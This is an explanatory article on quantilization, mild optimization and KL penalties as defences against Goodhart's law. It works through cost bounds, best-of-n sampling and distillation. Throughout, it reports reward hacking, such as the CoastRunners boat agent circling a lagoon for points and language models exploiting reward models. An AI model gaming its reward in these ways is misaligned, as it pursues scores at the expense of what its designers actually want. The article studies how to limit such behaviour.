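# Quantilization and KL-regularized soft optimization

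## Why optimizing an imperfect goal goes wrong, and the idea of stopping short

Mild optimization, or soft optimization, is a proposal from AI safety research for systems whose goals are only roughly right. A system that optimizes mildly pursues its goal but stops short of the highest-scoring action it could take. It holds back because people can rarely write down exactly what they want, and a rough statement of a goal can work well for ordinary behaviour but fail badly at the extremes. One form, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a collection of actions that people already trust. A KL penalty, common in the training of language models, lowers a system's score for drifting away from a trusted starting point, and people often read it as the same idea.

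### The boat race

In 2016, the AI company OpenAI was training software agents on video games by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes what happened with one of the games, a motorboat race called CoastRunners. Most people think the point of the game is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced, and they used the game as an internal benchmark.

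The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The game score here is a proxy reward, a number the system receives that only approximates what its designers want. The true utility is what they want, and nobody writes it down in full. For the boat, it includes finishing the race and presumably many things no one thought to mention, such as not catching fire. The hidden cost is the harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, models true performance as the sum of the explicit reward and an implicit reward that the agent never observes. A hidden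 cost is then a negative implicit reward. Scoring high on the proxy while doing badly by true utility is called reward hacking or specification gaming. Carey's other examples include simulated creatures that were evolved for walking speed but grew large legs and fell over.

The boat's learning algorithm did not malfunction. A state is the situation at one moment: the boat's position and speed, and which targets are standing. A policy is a rule for acting that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explained the boat's behaviour as a side effect of a shaping reward, which is points given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, and here the highest-scoring policy was to go in circles. A stronger learning algorithm would presumably have got to the lagoon sooner.

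### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into the same problem decades before the boat race. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The idea went without a precise statement for decades.

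*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the simplest of which is regressional. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero and the same spread. Then on average half of any score is noise, so an option that scores 2 is really worth about 1, and an option that scores 6 is worth about 3. The gap between score and value grows from 1 to 3, but the higher-scoring option is still better on average, so in this case selecting harder leads to more disappointment but not to worse results.

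Extremal Goodhart is worse, because selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can tolerate. A relationship between measured wind and storm damage, learned in ordinary weather, then fails in a gale. The lagoon looks like a case of this. Among boats that go round the course, those that hit more targets probably do race better, so the researchers' assumption was reasonable for them.

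The other two mechanisms involve somebody's intervention. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without improving learning (causal Goodhart). People with goals of their own may also act on the measure for their own benefit (adversarial Goodhart). In a story from colonial India, which may be a legend, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

The harm from hard selection also depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model of goal plus error and varies the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. When errors follow a bell curve, the effect is very weak. When they follow a power law, huge errors are uncommon but never negligible. If that tail is also thicker than the goal's own, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring options.

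This is why a stronger search widens the gap even when the proxy stays the same. Suppose a boat can take 1,000 different courses and one of them, the lagoon, has the highest score. A program that tries ten courses at random and keeps the best will find the lagoon one time in a hundred. A program that tries all 1,000 will choose it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the danger as "optimizing too hard", which takes a system out of the range of typical outputs. Extremal Goodhart does not arise within that range. Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that the effect matters in proportion to the power behind the optimization, so it matters most in AI, where that power is growing.

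The designers could write a better score for the boat once someone had watched it, but a result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, limits this as a general remedy. The paper calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. If the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act at random, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the functions is constant, which makes that function useless as a guide. The theorem shows that harmful policy changes are possible, but not how often training will produce them. Over a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist, so the risk depends on which policies the agent can reach as well as on how good the score is.

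### Reward models and KL divergence

For a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, the state is the text so far, an action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the policy is the model itself. No one can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers have people compare pairs of answers and then train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict those judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

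Those numbers are again a proxy reward, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates how they can mislead. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better. The paper's experiments did not cover adversarial Goodhart, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and it warns against extrapolating its results to models that could.

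During RLHF, developers commonly keep a fixed copy of the language model from before this training, the reference model, and charge the new policy for its distance from it. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For each possible output one takes the probability ratio, which is how many times likelier that output is under the new policy than under the old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, with outputs weighted by how often the new policy produces them. For a new policy π and a trusted distribution γ:

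KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / γ(x) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a boat can either finish a race or circle in a lagoon. A trusted policy finishes 90 percent of the time and circles 10 percent of the time. After training on the score, the new policy does each half of the time. Circling is now 5 times as likely, and ln 5 is about 1.61. Finishing is 5/9 as likely, and ln(5/9) is about −0.59. The KL divergence weights each logarithm by the new probability of that outcome, so it is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always circles would have a divergence of ln 10, about 2.30 nats, from the trusted policy, and an unchanged policy would have a divergence of zero.

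KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in the example changes it to about 0.37. It is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an action that the trusted policy gave zero probability. During training, a KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so a large enough gain in proxy reward can still outweigh the penalty for moving far from the trusted policy.

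### Between the maximizer and the imitator

One of the remedies Clark and Amodei suggested for the boat was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations. Nearly all human players try to finish the course, so an agent that copies them would try to finish it too. Such an agent, called an imitator, ignores the score and draws its actions from a trusted distribution over actions, called the base distribution γ. For instance, γ could be the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them. A maximizer, at the opposite extreme, takes whichever action scores highest.

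A quantilizer falls between them. It ranks the actions in γ by the proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction q. Carey points out that with q = 1 the quantilizer is the imitator, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer, though only over actions that γ gives some chance of happening. In the example with 1,000 courses, if the base distribution makes every course equally likely, the imitator ends up in the lagoon once in 1,000 tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the best 100 courses, so it ends up there once in 100 tries. With q = 0.01 it ends up there once in 10 tries, and the maximizer goes there every time.

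The tenfold steps in the example follow from a general limit. A q-quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. A policy trained under a KL penalty also falls between the reference and the maximizer, closer to the reference when the penalty is heavy and closer to the maximizer when it is light, but the penalty does not cap the increase in each action's probability in the same way.

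An intermediate q, between imitation and maximization, is meant to keep some of the maximizer's usefulness while limiting the risk. An imitator of people is no better than the people it imitates, and it repeats their mistakes at the same rate. Whether a given q is a good choice depends on how much of the proxy's gain is real and how bad the rare bad actions in the base distribution γ are.

### Where the idea came from

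Jessica Taylor published the central argument as a forum post on 28 September 2015, according to LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization*. She was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. MIRI announced her paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", in *New paper* in November 2015, ahead of a workshop at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The paper appears in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* collection. Carey calls it the first formal proposal for dealing with specification gaming. He also notes that Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch independently arrived at the same method in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world, where the proxy reward was the performance the model predicted.

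Taylor's abstract gives the example of an AI system told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The announcement adds a system told to reduce cancer rates, which might do so by giving people some other fatal illness. If γ is a distribution over things human researchers might plausibly do, that plan is very improbable under γ, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if the faulty goal ranks it near the top.

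MIRI presented quantilization as a way to make precise the idea of satisficing, which means settling for any option that clears some threshold. A threshold alone doesn't rule out extreme plans. Suppose an agent has to paint one car pink and accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. Painting the car passes, but so does taking over every paint factory in the country to raise the chance to 99.9999 percent. Capping the reward at one pink car and then maximizing doesn't help either, because any increase in the probability of painting that car still raises the expected reward. A quantilizer avoids this by sampling from a distribution in which such plans are rare.

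"Mild optimization" is a broader term for any method with this aim. LessWrong (2020) describes it as an approach for mitigating Goodhart's law, in which the agent pursues its goal in a "milder" way instead of maximizing a fixed objective. It differs from making an agent low-impact, which means penalizing its side effects. A low-impact agent could still try as hard as possible to minimize a flawed measure of side effects, and Goodhart's law would then apply to that measure too.

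The claims for quantilizers were modest from the start. MIRI's announcement said that the approach was not a complete solution and depended strongly on the choice of γ. It also said Taylor had shown that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. LessWrong still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

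## How a quantilizer chooses, and what its cost bound guarantees

A quantilizer ranks actions by expected proxy reward. To find the top fraction q of the base distribution γ, it goes down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under γ until the total reaches q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ.

The running total rarely lands exactly on q. The action that brings it to q or beyond is the threshold action, and usually only part of its probability fits. Carey defines the quantilizer's probabilities Q(a) as follows:

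- Q(a) = γ(a) / q, if a ranks above the threshold action
- Q(a) = 1 − (total γ above the threshold) / q, if a is the threshold action
- Q(a) = 0, if a ranks below the threshold action

As a made-up example, suppose the CoastRunners boat has only ten possible courses, and there are 20 targets worth 5 points each on the way to the finish. Let γ be how often human players take each course, and let q be 0.2.

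| Course | Proxy reward | Probability under γ | Running total | Quantilizer's probability | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles in the lagoon | 120 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Finishes, hits every target | 100 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Finishes, misses 1 | 95 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Finishes, misses 2 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| Finishes, misses 4 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
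| Finishes, misses 6 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Finishes, misses 8 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Finishes, misses 10 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Finishes, misses 14 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Finishes, misses 18 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The top three courses have a total probability of 0.15, which leaves 0.05 of the 0.2 for the fourth. Players take the fourth course with probability 0.15, so the quantilizer keeps only a third of that, and the course's new probability is 0.05 / 0.2, or 0.25. The players average 72.9 points and the quantilizer averages 96.

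When actions tie, Carey follows Taylor in letting the designer order them arbitrarily, but the order can greatly change their probabilities. If missing one target and missing two both scored 95, the quantilizer would choose them with probabilities 0.50 and 0.25 under one order, and 0 and 0.75 under the other. The doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) removes this arbitrariness by sharing the remaining probability among tied actions in proportion to γ. The probabilities would then be 0.30 and 0.45, each three times the action's base probability.

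### The bound on hidden cost

Actions above the threshold meet the limit of 1/q on the probability ratio because their ratio is exactly 1/q by definition. The threshold action and the actions above it together hold at least q of the base probability, so giving each of them γ(a)/q would make the probabilities add up to 1 or more. The threshold action receives only what brings the sum to exactly 1, so its probability is at most γ(a)/q.

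The cost guarantee follows in one line. Let C(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and assume it is never negative. Then:

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·C(a) = E_γ[C] / q

E_Q and E_γ are averages under the quantilizer and the base distribution. In MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected cost of γ, and one that draws from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times. If people do something disastrous once in a million tries, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1 percent of their actions does it at most once in 10,000 tries on average, however highly the proxy ranks it.

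A quantilizer can limit the risk of a disastrous action without anyone knowing which action it is. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even though the picker can't be sure that any particular apple is good. Quantilizing is like first throwing out most of the heap using a rough test of quality, then picking at random from the rest. If the rotten apple passes the test, it makes up a larger share of what remains, but by at most a known factor.

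In the boat example, suppose circling in the lagoon has a hidden cost of 200 and the other courses have none. The players' average hidden cost is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The quantilizer's is 0.05 × 200 = 10, which is five times as high, the most the bound allows. Its true utility averages 96 − 10 = 86, compared with 70.9 for an imitator of the players and −80 for a maximizer.

The bound limits expected cost only relative to γ, so it guarantees little if γ's own expected cost is high. If people cause some harm once in 50 tries, a 1 percent quantilizer based on human behavior could cause it every time without breaking the bound. Finding a trustworthy γ is a separate problem, as is handling repeated decisions, where the factor 1/q can apply again at every step.

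### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor's case for quantilization over other ways of stopping short of maximizing, which Carey restates with proofs, compares worst cases. Suppose the designers know that hidden cost averages at most k under γ but don't know which actions carry it. For any strategy S, let r be the largest probability ratio S(a)/γ(a) over all actions a. By the same argument, the expected hidden cost of S is at most r × k.

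The worst case reaches that limit. An opponent who sees the strategy before placing the hidden cost can put all of it on the action a whose ratio is r, and make it k/γ(a) there. The average cost is still k under γ, but it is r × k under S. For instance, a strategy that makes the perfect run half of the time raises that run's probability from 0.04 to 0.5, a ratio of 12.5. A hidden cost of 50 on that run would average 2 among the players and 25 under the strategy. Under the quantilizer with q = 0.2, no hidden cost that averages 2 among the players can average more than 10.

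A strategy's guaranteed true utility is therefore its average proxy reward minus r × k. For a given r, a quantilizer with q = 1/r has the highest average proxy reward of any strategy that keeps all its ratios at or below r. If such a strategy sometimes takes a lower-scoring action when it could take a higher-scoring one more often, moving some probability from the lower to the higher raises the average without breaking the cap. Once no such move remains, the top actions are all at the cap, one action takes the remainder, and the rest have zero probability, which is how a quantilizer chooses. The best strategy overall is thus a quantilizer for some q, and varying q gives the best available trade-offs between proxy reward and worst-case cost.

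A strategy has no guarantee if it gives any probability to an action that never occurs under γ, because a cost on that action does not affect the average cost under γ. Carey points out that this is a problem for some common ways of mixing imitation with optimization. For example, an agent might add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to each action's proxy reward, then take the action with the highest total. If a million actions are equally likely under γ, the agent makes one of them a million times likelier. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any exact action has probability zero under γ, and the possible loss has no limit.

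Assuming that an opponent places costs after seeing the strategy is pessimistic, since the hidden costs in a boat race aren't chosen to hurt the boat. But the assumption is still relevant, because a hard search for high scores can concentrate probability on exactly the action that carries the hidden cost, as it did with the lagoon.

### When the proxy also leaves out benefits

The bound counts whatever the proxy omits as a cost, but a proxy can omit good things too. For example, a player who gives way to a struggling boat gets no points for it. Carey allows for both by adding to the proxy reward U an implicit reward I that may be positive or negative. The designers know only that I averages at least −k in human demonstrations, which serve as γ here. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave things out of the stated goal but must then show them in behaviour. He asks which strategy has the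 best guarantee given only this lower bound on the average and perhaps a limit on I.

Quantilizing is best when I has an upper limit, c. The guarantee is then:

E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q

When c = 0, there are no omitted benefits, and this is Taylor's bound. The extra term comes from applying the 1/q argument to c − I, which is how far an action's omitted benefit falls below the maximum, c. This shortfall is never negative and averages at most c + k in the demonstrations, so it averages at most (c + k)/q under the quantilizer.

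Even a modest c can weaken the guarantee considerably. In the boat example with k = 2, allowing omitted benefits of up to 10 points lowers the guarantee for q = 0.2 from 86 to 46, well below the imitator's 70.9. The best choice of q rises from 0.3 to 0.7, where the guarantee is 76. The guarantee weakens because benefits in the demonstrations can mask harms. Players' small courtesies may offset their rare disasters in the average, and a quantilizer can then make the disasters more frequent while dropping the courses on which people were courteous.

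If I has a lower limit of −c but no upper limit, quantilizing loses its advantage. A maximizer can lose at most c to omitted harm, so it guarantees the highest proxy reward minus c. An imitator still guarantees the average proxy reward minus k. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. With c = 30, the boat's maximizer guarantees 90 and the imitator 70.9, but the quantilizer with q = 0.2 guarantees only 66. The opponent can set I to −30 on all four courses that the quantilizer uses, and keep the players' average loss within k by putting a huge benefit on a course that the quantilizer excludes. If c is above 49.1, imitation has a better guarantee than maximizing.

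When I is unbounded in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often, so the opponent can put a loss on the first and a balancing gain on the second. In the boat example, the opponent could assign a loss of 100X to the lagoon and a gain of 5X to missing four targets. These cancel out on average across the players, but the quantilizer with q = 0.2 loses 5X on average, and X can be arbitrarily large.

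These results depend on what the designers can learn from watching people. Carey assumes that they know only the net average of I, in which good and bad cancel. Suppose they can instead bound the average overestimate, where the overestimate is the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds true utility, or zero if it doesn't. The overestimate is never negative, so the original bound applies to it. A quantilizer then keeps its guarantee of E_Q[U] − k/q, where k is now the bound on the average overestimate, even if omitted benefits are unbounded. But to find k, the designers have to judge actions one by one, because knowing that the demonstrations went well overall isn't enough.

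Which assumption is realistic depends on the task. An autonomous agent with open-ended goals can do enormous good or harm through consequences that nobody foresees, so any limit on I is hard to defend. Quantilizing is easier to justify for narrower tasks, where people have expressed everything important either in the score or in their own conduct, and where the system will not make large unnoticed benefits rarer. Doing somewhat better than people must also be enough for the task. Carey concludes that the theory gives useful guarantees only when the omitted reward has an upper limit, though he expects quantilizing to help more widely in practice. His experiments, described in the next section, are a first test of that expectation.

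### How q can be too large or too small

For the boat, with no omitted benefits and a hidden cost that averages 2 among the players, different values of q have these guarantees:

| q | Average proxy reward | Largest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitator) | 72.9 | 2 | 70.9 |
| 0.5 | 88.4 | 4 | 84.4 |
| 0.3 | 94.0 | 6.7 | 87.3 |
| 0.2 | 96.0 | 10 | 86.0 |
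| 0.05 | 104.0 | 40 | 64.0 |
| 0.01 (always the lagoon) | 120.0 | 200 | −80.0 |

With a large q, the quantilizer draws too many mediocre courses and gives up reward it could have had at little risk. A small q makes it draw mostly from the few courses at the very top, including the harmful one, and at q = 0.05 its guarantee is already worse than an imitator's.

Sometimes no q works. Suppose the courses scoring 90 or more are exactly those that involve ramming other boats, and players take them in 30 percent of their races. A quantilizer with any q of 0.3 or less then rams in every race. A larger q makes it ram less often, but only because it also picks low-scoring courses. Since the high-scoring courses are also the costly ones, the designers need a better proxy.

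The best q also depends on how steeply the proxy reward rises towards the top of the ranking. If all actions score about the same, imitation is best, because there is little to gain from leaving γ. If the hidden cost under γ is zero, lowering q adds no hidden cost, provided that the system takes only actions that γ includes. If the hidden cost under γ is above zero, the bound on the system's hidden cost doubles each time q halves. Moving q towards zero is then worthwhile only if the average proxy reward keeps rising at least that fast, which would be very unusual.

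When the base distribution is over human actions, one can very loosely read q as a level of skill. A 0.001-quantilizer performs about as well, as judged by the proxy, as the best of a thousand human attempts. The comparison fails when the highest-scoring attempts are lucky accidents or exploits.

Another design draws from every action that scores within some percentage of the maximum, instead of from a top fraction. It is less likely to admit mediocre actions but more likely to be too strict, since the maximum score may be an error. In the boat example, a margin of 20 percent below the lagoon's 120 points leaves only the lagoon and the perfect run, which is the same as choosing q = 0.05.

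This design makes more sense if the designers cap the reward and know an ordinary way to reach the cap. For example, they could ask a system to make one paperclip, give no credit for a second, and leave wire and simple tools available. At least one safe plan then scores close to the maximum, and many similar safe plans probably do too. The designers have to predict correctly that such a plan exists, but they can be fairly confident of this for a paperclip they could make themselves.

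### Setting q from how far the proxy can be trusted

A designer who picks q by hand is guessing how much hidden cost there is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that receive faulty reward signals. It also takes the quantilizing threshold as given, and leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust it while acting.

One way to choose q is to measure the proxy's error. People judge the true utility of a sample of actions from γ, and the designers compare those judgements with the proxy reward. If the average error is at most k, the best q maximizes E_Q[U] − k/q. A more accurate proxy justifies a smaller q, which means harder optimization. For the boat, an average error of 5 gives q = 0.5, an error of 2 gives q = 0.3, and an error of 0.5 gives q = 0.15.

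A more elaborate version replaces the single proxy reward with a spread of plausible values for each policy. Call this spread φ. It gives a probability density to every value that a policy's true utility might have. The method has these steps:

1. The designers choose a measure of how badly φ does on a policy. The loss is −ln φ(v), where v is the policy's true utility, so it is low when φ gave high density to the right value.
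2. They find a number B that the average loss under γ very probably does not exceed. Such a number is a generalization bound. They can calculate one from a set of judged policies that they kept out of training.
3. They apply the 1/q argument to the loss. The argument requires a quantity that is never negative, so they add a constant C that is large enough to ensure this. The average loss under the new strategy, plus C, is then at most (B + C)/q, where 1/q is the strategy's largest probability ratio.
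4. They consider every utility function that is consistent with this limit, find the one under which the strategy would do worst, and choose the strategy whose worst case is best.

A more selective strategy has a smaller q, which loosens the limit and admits worse utility functions. The method therefore optimizes hard where tests show that φ is reliable and stays closer to γ where they don't. In toy calculations the result was often exactly a quantilizer. In other cases the strategy also left out the very top of the ranking, where the value estimates were noisiest. A heuristic explanation for both results is that the method still fills actions up to the cap, starting with the best, but ranks them by their worst plausible value. A lagoon with a high but very uncertain value could then drop out.

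The weak point is the error estimate, particularly for rare disasters. Suppose the designers check 50 courses drawn from the players' races. The lagoon comes up once in 100 races, so there is about a 60 percent chance that none of the 50 includes it. The measured error would then be zero, and the rule would give the smallest possible q, which sends the boat to the lagoon every time. A generalization bound allows for what the sample may have missed, but making it tight for a one-in-a-million harm would take millions of judged examples or some other argument.

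Theoretical bounds can instead be too loose. For one program that recognizes handwritten digits, a theoretical bound puts the error rate below about 16 percent, while the estimated true rate is 1.8 percent. A bound that loose would lead the designers to choose a much larger q than they need and give up performance unnecessarily.

Goodhart's law still applies even when q is well chosen. Some actions above the threshold will have scores that are too high by mistake, and the quantilizer will still favour them a little. The rule can keep the damage from growing as optimization gets stronger, because it allows a smaller q only when the proxy improves. It also matters that φ stays fixed once the system is in use, because a system that could update φ from human judgements might gain by influencing those judgements until φ became certain and the limit on optimization disappeared.

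Designers will also be tempted to lower q further than the rule allows. When the boat's designers lower q from 0.3 to 0.05, they see the average score rise from 94 to 104, but the scoreboard doesn't show that the guaranteed true utility falls from 87.3 to 64. Calculating q, rather than picking it by hand, at least gives them a reason not to go below it.

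## Building quantilizers by sampling and imitation, and how they fared in tests

The boat example has only ten courses, so we can list them all and pick out the top fraction. A language model can produce far too many answers to list, and nobody knows exactly how often people would take each action. Real systems therefore have to approximate a quantilizer. They can draw many outputs from the base distribution and choose among the best, or they can train on only the highest-scoring records of human behaviour.

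### Choosing among samples

A program can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing 100 outputs from γ, scoring each with the proxy reward, and picking one of the top 10 at random. It must be able to sample from γ and score the outputs, but it doesn't need to compute their probabilities.

The cap on the probability ratio still holds exactly. If the program draws n outputs and picks one of the top k at random, an output x appears n × γ(x) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1/k chance of being picked. The program therefore produces x with probability at most (n/k) × γ(x). With n = 100 and k = 10, no output becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was under γ. The program loses only a little reward, since its pick averages about the 94.6th percentile of γ, against the 95th for an exact quantilizer.

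Best-of-n is the case k = 1, where the program keeps the highest-scoring draw. Developers of language models often use it because it improves answers without further training. Its cap is n, because it can produce x only if x is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × γ(x). It therefore has the same guarantee on hidden cost as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. This argument doesn't involve the scores, so it covers any rule for picking one of n draws, however bad the proxy reward is.

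Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out the exact distribution. For an output y, let p≤(y) be the probability that a random draw from γ scores no higher than y, and p<(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The probability that best-of-n produces y is then:

γ(y) × p≤(y)^(n−1) × Σ (p<(y) / p≤(y))^(i−1), with i running from 1 to n

The middle factor is never more than 1 and shrinks quickly for outputs that rank low. The sum lies between 1 and n, so the probability ratio cannot exceed n. If the scores vary continuously, ties never happen and the sum equals n. An output that scores higher than a share u of γ is then n × u^(n−1) times as likely as under γ. With n = 10, the best output becomes 10 times as likely and a median one about 0.02 times as likely.

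In the boat race, best-of-5 and a quantilizer with q = 0.2 have the same cap but spread their choices differently:

| Course | Probability under γ | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles in the lagoon | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Finishes, hits every target | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.177 |
| Finishes, misses 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.330 |
| Finishes, misses 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.276 |
| Finishes, misses 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.137 |
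| Finishes, misses 6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Finishes, misses 8 or more | 0.30 | 0 | 0.002 |

Best-of-5 averages 92.9 points, compared with 96 for the quantilizer, because its five draws sometimes include nothing good. Both send the boat to the lagoon about one time in 20.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base distribution

With continuous scores, the KL divergence of best-of-n from γ has a simple formula:

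KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-n sampling, the probability ratio is n × u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher than the chosen output. The ratio's logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), reviewing earlier work in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, note that this formula is an upper limit when ties are possible. For a quantilizer with q = 1/n, every output it can produce has a ratio of exactly n, so its divergence is ln n.

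| n | Cap on the ratio, both methods | KL, best-of-n | KL, quantilizer with q = 1/n | Average percentile, best-of-n | Average percentile, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 90.9 | 95.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 99.0 | 99.5 |

For a given cap on the probability ratio, the quantilizer reaches a higher average rank than best-of-n, as its optimality proof implies, but for a given KL divergence best-of-n does better. Best-of-10 uses 1.40 nats, and a quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q of about 0.25 and an average percentile of only 87.7. Which method is better therefore depends on whether one should limit the largest ratio or the average logarithm of the ratio, which the next section discusses.

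The divergence also grows slowly. Best-of-1000 is only 5.9 nats from γ, although it can make a harmful output almost 1,000 times as likely.

### Training one model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n requires n complete answers for every one that a user sees. Sessa and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, avoid this cost by training a single model to give answers with roughly the probabilities that best-of-n would give them. They call the method BOND, for best-of-n distillation. It has three parts:

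1. For each answer the model produces, the program estimates its percentile. It draws some answers to the same prompt from the reference model and counts how many score no higher.
2. Training moves the model's distribution towards that of best-of-n, using KL divergence in both directions. One direction penalizes the model for rarely giving answers that best-of-n gives often. The other penalizes it for giving answers that best-of-n rarely gives.
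3. The program uses a small n and repeats the process. Best-of-n applied to the results of best-of-n is the same as best-of-n² on the original distribution, so after some training the current model takes the place of the reference model and training continues from there.

In a test on summarizing articles, with n = 8 and 16 reference answers per prompt, training on both directions at equal weight brought the model close to best-of-8 by both measures, while training on one direction alone did not. Sessa and colleagues also trained Gemma, Google's family of open models, and report higher reward for a given KL divergence than with standard reinforcement learning, and better benchmark results.

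Sessa and colleagues also found that best-of-n is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 1/(n − 1) if the reward is, apart from a small correction, the logarithm of the answer's percentile. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd then raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so the reward mainly pushes the model away from bad answers. The reward also depends only on rank, so an answer with an absurdly high score gains no more than any other top answer. The researchers conjecture that these features make the method more resistant to reward hacking.

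Distillation weakens the cap. The trained model only approximates best-of-n, and even if its average divergence from best-of-n is small, a rare answer can become far more than n times as likely as under the reference model. Each time the distilled model becomes the new reference, the cap relative to the original reference is also multiplied by n. Designers who rely on the cap therefore need to count replacements, since ten of them with n = 2 raise it to 2^10, or 1,024.

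The guarantee is also relative to the distribution the samples come from. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes another training method, which rewards an answer for its rank among the reference model's answers. Its developers drew those answers at temperature 1, which uses the model's own probabilities. In early experiments they tried a lower temperature, which makes likely answers even likelier, and got a narrower range of rewards and worse results. Lowering the temperature in a quantilizer would also change γ, and a cap measured from the altered γ gives little information about the original.

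### When more samples make the answer worse

Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1, except that the top 1 percent are exploits worth nothing. A single draw is then worth 0.49 on average, and the best of 10 is worth 0.81. The best of 100 is worth 0.36, because 63 percent of the time the draws include an exploit, which is then always chosen. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.85, since a tenth of the answers it picks from are exploits.

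This rise and fall is reward hacking at inference time, meaning while the system is in use rather than in training. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the hacking threshold. They proved that, as n grows, the true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. A designer looking for the best n therefore never has to choose between several peaks. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows for cases where more samples always help, always hurt, or hurt at first and then help.

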